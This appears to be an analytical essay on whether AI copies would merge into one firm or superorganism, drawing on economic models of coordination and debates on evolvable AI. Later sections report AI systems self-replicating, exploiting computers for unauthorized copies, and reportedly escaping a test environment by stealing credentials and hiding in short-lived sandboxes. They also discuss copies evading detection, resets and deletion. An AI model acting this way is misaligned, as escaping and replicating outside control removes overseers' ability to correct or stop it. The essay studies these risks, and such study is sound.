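*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) applies similar reasoning to specialization. In its model, identical workers divide the tasks needed to make a product. In a larger team, each member does fewer tasks and gets better at them. Without coordination costs, the best team would include everyone in the market. But members of large teams have more reason to shirk, because each gets a smaller share of the output. An essential specialist can also hold out for more pay, and misunderstandings become more likely.

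In a team of n members, net output per member is B(n) − C(n), where B is the benefit of specialization per member and C is the coordination cost per member. Suppose B(n) = √n and C(n) = 0.05n.

| Team size | Benefit per member | Net output, cost 0.05n | Net output, cost 0.025n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 900 | 30 | −15 | 7.5 |

A team is at its best size when one more member would raise the benefit and the cost by the same amount. With a benefit of √n and a cost of 0.05n, this means 1/(2√n) = 0.05, so n = 100. Halving the cost per member raises the best size to 400. In general, if the cost is cn, the best size is 1/(4c²). Reducing c can therefore make the best team much larger, but its size stays finite unless c falls to zero.

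A team in this model can include more than one firm. Becker and Murphy count a company that supplies car doors to General Motors as part of the team that makes the cars. The model therefore implies that lower coordination costs allow more people or AI systems to work together, but not that they will have one owner or one set of goals.

According to *The Demand for Coordination*, easier communication often reduces specialization, because broad jobs and frequent communication among workers complement each other.

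### One AI running everything

Becker and Murphy note that families can divide labor extensively because relatives who care about one another are less inclined to shirk. The computer engineer Wei Dai makes a similar point about copies of an AI in his 2019 post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*.

Dai's post starts from the premise that coordination costs stop companies from growing despite their economies of scale, and attributes nearly all of these costs to differences in values. Managers monitor employees who would rather be doing something else. Job candidates spend years earning qualifications to prove their ability, and departments hide information to protect their budgets. Copies of an AGI that were all loyal to the chief executive would have no reason to do these things, and could ask one another for honest information. Dai concludes that it might be most efficient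 for copies of one AGI to control everything.

The argument depends heavily on the copies sharing a goal. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, agree that developers might be able to design AI agents that don't shirk. But they compare the goals developers set in training to incomplete contracts, which cannot cover every situation. Developers therefore can't be sure what their agents are trying to achieve. Until they can be sure, a company made of copies will still have to monitor its workers.

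The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for AGIs loyal to one person, but doubted that it applied to a collection of AI services, each trained for its own task. Such services might have conflicting goals. Dai agreed, and saw this as a reason to expect competition to favor a single AGI over separate services.

They disagreed more about competition between countries. Shah pointed out that inefficient countries don't usually disappear as inefficient companies do, so nothing forces a country to adopt the most efficient arrangement. Dai replied that inefficient countries would still fall behind in resources and bargaining power. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

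### Costs that shared goals leave in place

Shah's main objection came from working in large companies, where the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Even workers who wanted exactly what the company wanted would have this difficulty.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI run a hospital network and all want to shorten waiting times. The copy that schedules operations still has to find out how many beds are free, even though none of the others would lie about it. If every copy reads a report from every other copy, they read 999,000 reports in total, and 2,000 copies would read almost four million. Summaries would save reading but leave out details that someone might need.

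*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a measure of coordination costs. For each exchange between agents, it adds up the tokens and time used, the handover itself, the information lost in summaries, any shift in meaning, and the work of checking and supervision. Only some of the checking and supervision is meant to catch dishonesty, and the rest would be necessary even if every agent had the same goal.

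Coordination costs can be large even among agents working on the same task, as in the Minecraft tests by Kim and colleagues. Hadfield and Koh expect communication to limit AI organizations less than human ones, because AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, while people often know more than they can put into words. But agents still have to work out what each message means for their plan.

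Dai had an answer to Shah that works even if communication has a cost. A large organization could use what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division would run like a separate company, and the chief executive would step in only rarely, when coordinating them was worthwhile. The organization would avoid most of the cost of a detailed common plan and still gain something from being a single organization.

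This is a strong reply, because an organization that can imitate separate companies should do at least as well as them. Shah became more convinced that conflicts of interest cause most coordination costs. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matched values might coordinate poorly.

### Merging two sets of goals

Unlike loyal copies, other AIs may start with different goals. Wei Dai (2008) had earlier suggested, in *trade or merge?*, how they might still become one agent. When two companies merge, their employees keep their own interests, so the new company still has to supervise them. Two AIs could instead build a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, and give it everything they owned. They would have to verify its goals only once, while building it.

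The proposal assumes that each AI has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the AI wants it. Suppose A and B can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Value to A | Value to B | Average, equal weights | Average, 80 percent weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If A and B have equal weights, the merged AI chooses Z, a good compromise. If A has 80 percent of the weight, the AI chooses X, and B gets nothing. So A and B still have to bargain over the weights, though only once. They also need to put their numbers on a common scale, because multiplying all of B's numbers by ten would have much the same effect as giving B more weight.

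A more basic objection is that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's source code to people looking at each other's brain scans. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights. The 2019 argument avoids this problem because copies of one AGI could be loyal to the same person without an explicit utility function.

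If AIs did learn to inspect one another, trade would become easier too. Hadfield and Koh describe research on programs that can read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program can cooperate on condition that the other's code will do the same, so both can cooperate even in a single game. Dai's proposal may still have an advantage, because it seems easier to check an AI that both parties are building than to prove what code an existing one is running.

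Dai thought that a whole society of AIs could merge into a singleton. AIs that could not merge directly might rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party checking that everyone did so. But this process might stop when two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

### Two monopolies that supply each other

Dai's 2019 post gives another reason for merger. When monopolies in different industries merge, they can supply each other at cost instead of adding a markup.

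Suppose one company is the only maker of a chemical and another is the only company that can turn it into a medicine. Each unit of medicine takes one unit of the chemical, and production costs nothing. Customers buy Q units of medicine when the price is P = 10 − Q.

If the chemical costs w per unit, the medicine maker earns (10 − Q − w) × Q, which is highest when Q = (10 − w)/2. The chemical maker therefore earns w × (10 − w)/2, which is highest when w = 5. The medicine maker buys 2.5 units and sells them for 7.5 each. It earns 6.25 and the chemical maker earns 12.5, for a total of 18.75. Each company adds a markup without taking into account the sales the other loses as a result.

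After a merger, the medicine division gets the chemical at its production cost of zero. The company then earns (10 − Q) × Q, which is highest when it sells 5 units at a price of 5.

| Arrangement | Price of medicine | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, with a price per unit | 7.5 | 2.5 | 18.75 |
| Merged | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Separate, with a fixed fee and supply at cost | 5 | 5 | 25 |

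As the last row shows, a contract called a two-part tariff can achieve the same result as a merger. The chemical maker supplies any amount at cost, which is zero here, in return for a fixed fee. The medicine maker then does best to sell 5 units at a price of 5, and earns 25 before paying the fee. Any fee between 12.5 and 18.75 leaves both companies better off than before. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues suggest in *The Coasean Singularity?* that providers of AI agents may use two-part tariffs by charging a subscription plus a price per request.

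Hidden information can prevent such a deal. Suppose demand might be weaker, with P = 8 − Q, and only the medicine maker knows whether it is. If demand is weak, the medicine maker can earn at most 16 before the fee, so it would refuse a fee of 18 that it would accept if demand were strong. It also has a reason to claim that demand is weak when it isn't, so the chemical maker has a reason not to believe it. Copies of one AI with a common goal could share the true figures. A merger is therefore better than the contract if it makes the parties honest, but not simply because it removes the double markup.

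Even the merged company sells too little. Since production costs nothing, an efficient economy would supply all 10 units that customers want. Dai argues that such losses would disappear if one AGI controlled the whole economy, but the AGI would have to care about the customers as well as the company's profit.

### AI agents also make markets cheaper

AI could reduce the cost of trade as well as management. Coase's market costs come from activities such as comparing prices, negotiating and monitoring contracts. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents may be able to do these very cheaply. An agent can carry on many negotiations at once and for much longer than a person would. However, cheap agents can cause congestion, for example by flooding employers with job applications, and sellers may respond to them by making prices harder to compare.

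Coase had considered the same question about the telephone, which made it cheaper both to manage a distant office and to deal with a distant supplier. The effect on the size of firms depends on which cost falls more. In the example with $50 transaction costs, halving only those costs would leave the firm with two services in-house instead of four or five. Halving only the management costs would let it save money by keeping nine services in-house and break even on a tenth. If both costs fell by half, it would still keep four or five.

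Several economists expect AI to favor large firms. In Hadfield and Koh's model, firms can merge or split their capabilities, and as the cost of holding many capabilities together falls, the economy can shift suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reconsider Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is spread among many people. For instance, a local manager may know from experience which customers will pay late. AI could record such knowledge and help headquarters process it, so headquarters would have less need to leave decisions to the manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. However, a larger firm could still use many separate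 AI systems instead of a single unified one.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect some industries to favor many small specialists over one large organization. If 100 software services each need a custom connection to every other, someone has to maintain 4,950 connections. If they all use one standard protocol, 100 are enough. Customers could then combine services from many specialists, each of which would spread the cost of keeping up with new laws or medical guidelines over many clients.

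Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that this depends on the cost of checking the results, which must rise more slowly per job than the number of specialists involved. Large firms may regain their advantage if every new combination needs its own tests or if one company gains control of the protocol. A standard protocol would also simplify connections inside a large firm, so it doesn't favor markets by itself. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have an interest in the prediction.

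*Going Headless?* (2026) makes a narrower prediction about companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law or accounting. Customers have usually bought these products because combining separate parts was more expensive. As agents take over the work of combining them, customers should pay less for parts that an agent can easily combine and keep paying for those it can't.

Assigning responsibility for mistakes may be one of the harder parts of dividing work among organizations. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that the organization that does a task may not be the one that can account for it. A hospital might buy a diagnosis from one company and keep the evidence for it with another. If the diagnosis is wrong, the hospital has to work out who made the mistake. Using a single supplier could make that easier.

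Lower management costs would make a merger more attractive to the drug designer and the drug tester, while lower contracting costs would let them keep more of the gain without merging. The fall in coordination costs that Dai expects therefore supports merger only if the cost of trade does not fall as much.

### Why a planner needs an outside test

One old objection to central planning was that nobody had enough computing power to plan a whole economy. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes that this objection has weakened, since companies now routinely solve logistics problems with millions of variables. But a planner with plenty of computing power can still pursue the wrong target.

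Suppose a company rewards its teams for gaining daily users. The teams may do so by giving away products at a loss, and every internal report would look good until the company ran out of money. Branwen describes firms as having a fast inner process of planning and a slow outer test, which is whether they make a profit or go bankrupt. The outer test provides very little information, because a single bankruptcy may follow billions of decisions, but a firm can't pass it indefinitely by looking good on its own measures.

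*What fully automated firms will look like* uses this argument to explain why one firm might not take over the entire economy. Patel expects AI firms to grow much larger than today's because copies can communicate so well. But a firm that grows too large risks losing touch with what customers want, so the market would still help correct its plans.

Shah raised a related concern about Dai's divisions model. Divisions that no longer compete with outside firms succeed or fail together, so it is harder to tell which ones do their jobs well. Dai replied that each division could keep its own profit-and-loss accounts, and the company could close those that lost more than they contributed to the rest. Shah agreed that this might work, unless each division had become the only supplier in its field.

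The merged monopoly's internal accounts can hide how useful a division is. To sell the best amount of medicine, the company supplies the chemical to its own medicine division at a price of zero. The chemical division then has no revenue, and the whole profit of 25 appears in the medicine division's accounts. A higher internal price would make the chemical division look profitable, but the medicine division would sell too little if it treated that price as a real cost. The company could solve this with an internal fixed fee, but it would have to choose the fee itself. Independent companies can refuse a fee and look for another partner, which gives them some evidence of what the chemical is worth.

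A single AI could get some outside evidence without a market, for example by testing whether a drug cures patients or by letting its divisions compete. But if copies of one model ran all the divisions, they might make the same mistakes. And if nobody outside the organization were free to try other uses for the money spent on the drug, it would be hard to judge whether that money would have done more good elsewhere.

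Market tests have serious weaknesses too. Branwen notes that a large company such as Sears can take decades to fail, and that successful companies can't reliably copy themselves, so good management spreads slowly. A few large rivals might test each other enough, even if each consisted of millions of AI copies working toward one goal.

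## Whether selection would turn copies into a superorganism

Even a merger that would benefit everyone involved needs something to bring it about, such as natural selection among systems that copy themselves, competition among firms, or a decision by people who control the systems. In 2010 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that selection and competition would turn software copies of human minds into superorganisms, but Robin Hanson disagreed. In 2026 a dispute among biologists and philosophers raised the related question of who controls the copying of AI systems.

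### Selection, competition and design

Natural selection requires variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and offspring that resemble their parents. Groups of merged AI systems could spread by natural selection only if the groups themselves had offspring. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) tests for a major transition by whether the whole reproduces and passes on its traits. A fleet of copies that only grows would fail this test, because it would have to found new fleets that inherited its way of working. Rainey describes current language models as persisting without descent, because developers retrain and update them but the models do not reproduce independently.

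Firms vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Branwen's explanation, quoted in *What fully automated firms will look like*, is that companies are made of people, and people can't be copied.

Competition can still change which firms exist. Suppose an industry has 50 firms with merged AI systems and 50 with separate ones, and each year 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second go bankrupt. After five years, about 30 firms with merged systems and eight with separate ones remain. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that such a shift counts as Darwinian evolution even if nothing reproduces. But bankruptcy only removes existing firms. Rainey suggests that a firm whose routines and training methods were stored in portable AI systems could copy them to a new site and found a descendant that resembled it.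 Successful firms could then multiply, and their descendants could improve on them.

Designers can merge AI systems without any firm going bankrupt or any system producing offspring. The directors of the two drug laboratories could merge their systems because they expected a profit, and a regulator could forbid the merger. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution becomes less Darwinian as foresighted designers direct it, as changes come in large leaps, and as improvements spread between lineages, all of which happen in AI development.

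Selection and design can also work together. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems propose their successors without human control, and people decide which ones run.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers brain emulations, which are software models that behave like particular human brains. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, even if the group has no queen or castes.

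The argument starts from emulations being easy to copy. A group could save an emulation when it is rested and alert, run a copy on a short job, delete the copy, and start the next job with a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to go on living would prefer to escape, so these gains would go to groups whose members accept deletion.

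Some people might accept being deleted if a copy of them survived. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might die for a cause, as soldiers do, particularly if other copies would carry on their projects. Whoever chose people to emulate could look for these attitudes and experiment with ways to strengthen them.

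Copies of one saved state also begin with the same loyalties, so testing some of them in staged situations and inspecting their software reveals something about all of them. Because experience might later change their values, each copy works only briefly before a fresh one replaces it. Returning to the same saved state limits the differences that can build up among copies, much as growing from a single cell limits those among a body's parts.

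Competition would favor superorganisms. Suppose owners keep copying ordinary emulations until each earns just enough to cover its hardware rent of $30 a day. If members of a superorganism produce 20 percent more, each can pay up to $36. Once they bid the rent above $30, ordinary emulations can no longer afford to run.

A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects it to fall behind countries that allowed them. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers, self-interested individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and use captured resources to make new copies. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition.

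### From emulations to trained models

Copying and resetting carry over directly to trained models, since a developer can already start every job from the same weights with an empty memory. Experiments on copies do too, since developers can train many variants and keep the best.

The argument about sacrifice depends much more on emulating humans. *Instrumental succession* contrasts human minds, which natural selection shaped to serve reproduction, with AI systems that people engineer. A trained model need not have inherited a fear of death. This makes deletion easier, but it also removes the advantage that superorganisms have in Shulman's contest. If no model resists deletion, every owner can gain from deleting copies, and the owners can remain rivals. Superorganisms would regain their advantage only if some AI systems resisted deletion and could keep themselves running.

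The assumption of shared loyalty is less secure for AI models than for emulations. An emulation's motives would come from a known person, whereas developers can't be certain what goals training has produced. Behavioral tests can also miss rare failures. If a model turned against its owner in one situation in a million, a test of 10,000 situations would miss this 99 percent of the time. A fleet of copies, all with the same flaw, would encounter such a situation about once a day if it handled a million situations daily.

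Shulman's emulations earn wages and rent hardware, so a productive group can use its own income to outbid others. An owned model has no income, so how many copies of it run depends on what its owner, or its owner's customers, will pay for.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson's October 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but disputes how much better, at what cost and over what range.

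Hanson disputes the premise that shared values bring large gains, because people coordinate in other ways and even creatures with identical values may coordinate poorly. The experiments on teams of copies show that this objection applies equally to trained models.

The premise that shared values are easy to maintain seems plausible if a mind stores its values in a small file, separate from everything else, but Hanson doubts that large minds work this way. If parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. This objection has some force for neural networks, because training a model for a new job changes the same weights that produce its other behavior.

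Shulman's resets would prevent such changes, but Hanson argues that they would also reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to combine into one mind with all their skills. A group that relies on a single version would have to use the one that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. This is an objection to the premise that a superorganism's members would be more productive, and it is Hanson's strongest point about trained models, since merging specialized models causes similar losses. An owner can avoid some of the loss by keeping several saved versions, but would then have to test the loyalty of each.

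Another objection is that selecting for even more loyalty would sacrifice something else, such as mental agility. Hanson expects this because human evolution has already favored people who fit into loyal teams. His reasoning assumes that selection starts from evolved humans. Trained models may have a similar trade-off, but that would need separate evidence.

Hanson also disputes the premise that trade cannot replace merger, arguing that property rights, contracts and trade can capture most of the gains. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to stop running when it could no longer pay. Someone would still have to enforce the agreement if the emulation changed its mind, whereas a superorganism could limit its own copying without going to court. Hanson replies that emulations would need a legal system anyway to protect them from other groups, so extending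 it to dealings among copies would add little. Shulman is less confident about enforcement, because the rewards for pirating a skilled worker would be enormous.

Finally, Hanson disputes that the gains continue at every size. A brain integrates its values more than a family does, and a firm more than a nation. If sharing values became easier, groups might grow somewhat larger, but that wouldn't mean one group would cover the world.

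### When are copies one agent?

Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* suggests that copies of an AGI could be something between a crowd of rivals and a superorganism. Ngo compares them to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. No single human could have taken over the world, but millions of people learning from one another did. A group of cooperating copies might likewise be worth treating as one collective AGI.

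Such a collective differs from a single AGI with many modules because its members may cooperate only because it suits each of them, whereas a developer trains the modules together toward one objective. Each member can also do many jobs and may have large-scale goals of its own. Ngo expects the collective to be less efficient than one integrated system, just as two people are less capable than one person with a brain twice the size. But it could reorganize itself more easily, and it would probably pursue goals less consistently because its members might have conflicting goals. Ngo adds that competition among members could instead lead the whole group to behave dangerously.

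Suppose the drug-design laboratory and the drug-testing laboratory each use a copy of the same model. The copies have identical weights, but the design laboratory tells its copy to buy a set of tests cheaply, while the testing laboratory tells its copy to sell the set at a high price.

Their memories soon differ as well. The buyer's notes record that its laboratory would pay up to $120,000 for the tests, and the seller's notes record that they would cost $80,000 to run. A single agent with both figures would see that the tests are worth doing, but these copies have reason to hide their figures from each other. The laboratories then keep training their copies, rewarding each for its own laboratory's profits, so the weights diverge too.

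A comment on Ngo's essay suggests two ways to tell whether systems are separate agents. One is to cut every connection between them and see whether each still pursues a goal. The other is to see whether one would act randomly to keep the other from predicting it, as opponents do in a game. By either test, the buyer and the seller are two agents, and they also lack the common goals and decision process that merger requires.

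Some differences between copies matter more than others. Separate memories alone would not make copies rivals, since copies with one owner and one goal could share information. The owner can also quickly reverse differences in their instructions. Training copies on different rewards has deeper effects because it changes their weights, and new instructions may not undo those changes.

Because the copies share an origin, each may still be good at guessing how the other reasons, and both may overlook the same flaw in the contract. But understanding each other's reasoning doesn't make them want the same outcome. Resetting the copies to their original state would make them similar again, but it would also erase what each had learned about its laboratory.

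### Who controls replication?

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in PNAS that evolvable AI may soon emerge (systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve). They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

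The three researchers think even breeding AI systems is risky. Farmers select cows for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers want humans to keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

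They demand complete control because partial control selects for copies that escape it. Suppose there are a million unauthorized copies, and one in a thousand belongs to a variant that a security program can't detect. If each sweep deletes 99 percent of the detectable copies, the hidden variant makes up about 9 percent of the survivors after one sweep and about 91 percent after two.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal with *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses his online essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He argues there that people still control how AI systems reproduce. One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that selects a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to rewrite it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see such methods as moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry points out that human designers chose the coding tests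 that largely determine which agents have successors.

They also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues compare the spread of these models to ecology, because the models are easy to copy and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions succeed. Boudry compares it to dog breeding, in which thousands of owners selected for different traits without a central plan. On this view, even a criminal who modifies a model for fraud is a breeder, and having many breeders makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve toward one selfish type.

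In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that present systems have no stake in their own reproduction. A model that deceives a user doesn't gain more descendants by doing so. Many AI products also assemble several models for a short task, leaving no lasting agent that could have interests. A reader objected that agents running OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The reader said the agents had stolen credentials and set up many short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection, and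 considered this self-preservation and replication. If the reader's account is right, AI agents can act against their developers' wishes, but evolution would also require them to produce successors that inherited their traits.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for this directly by asking whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on lasting changes, generate variants, face selection among them, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. The self-copying experiments establish the first of these abilities, but not that a population of AI systems is evolving outside human control. Boudry is therefore right that humans mostly control reproduction now, but this offers limited reassurance about more capable systems. Boudry expects some AI systems to escape eventually and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating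 agents.

Even if evolvable AI were a major evolutionary transition, the systems would not have to merge. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) separates changes in how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, larger unit of selection. Müller and colleagues warn mainly that evolving AI could dominate or replace humans, which a population of competing systems might do without merging.

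### One superorganism or several?

Natural selection among freely copying programs does not reliably produce cooperation. In Tierra, a simulated world where programs compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. A variant that copies itself faster can spread even if it contributes nothing to the others. Selection would favor cooperation among copies only if some structure kept groups of them apart and let successful groups multiply, as protocells do for genes.

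Breeding could provide that structure, but the result would depend on the breeders. A developer that wanted a loyal workforce could select copies that cooperated with one another. If rival developers did the same, there would be several superorganisms, each loyal to a different owner.

One lineage might still come to dominate. If it starts with 1 percent of all running copies and grows 20 percent faster than the others in each round of copying, it will make up half the population after about 25 rounds and 99 percent after about 50. This assumes that it keeps its advantage as it spreads, but the advantage could shrink if coordination became harder or if attackers learned to exploit a weakness shared by all its copies.

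A winning lineage also isn't necessarily a single agent. If every company ran the same best model, that model's lineage would have won, but the companies could go on competing. Similarly, the descendants of the first eukaryotic cells include both lions and the antelope they eat. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) appeal to past major transitions to argue that the idea of AI as a single, titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. The history of life supports them to the extent that earlier transitions produced many competing individuals, but none of those individuals could copy itself across the world in minutes.

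Boudry argues that evolutionary arms races rarely end in permanent victory, since parasites seldom wipe out their hosts and predators seldom eat all their prey. Human ancestors drove several large animal species to extinction, but Boudry attributes this to a great difference in intelligence. Escaped AI systems would have to compete with capable systems still under human control.

Shulman's route from several superorganisms to one depends partly on agreement. Two superorganisms could create inspection teams with copies from both sides and the power to search everywhere for forbidden weapons or experiments. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and regular resets would erase any secrets they had learned. More groups could join until the arrangement amounted to a singleton. They would have a reason to do so, because unrestrained competition might force them to adopt risky changes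 to their own minds. But members could keep different goals, so they would not have to merge.

A sole superorganism would face no outside competition, but selection could continue within it. Transmissible cancers, which Rainey discusses, began as cells of one animal and now spread between animals as independent lineages. A copy that found a way to avoid its resets could likewise start to multiply at the group's expense. If there were several superorganisms, one that failed to stop such copies might lose out to its rivals, but a sole superorganism would have only its internal controls to stop them.
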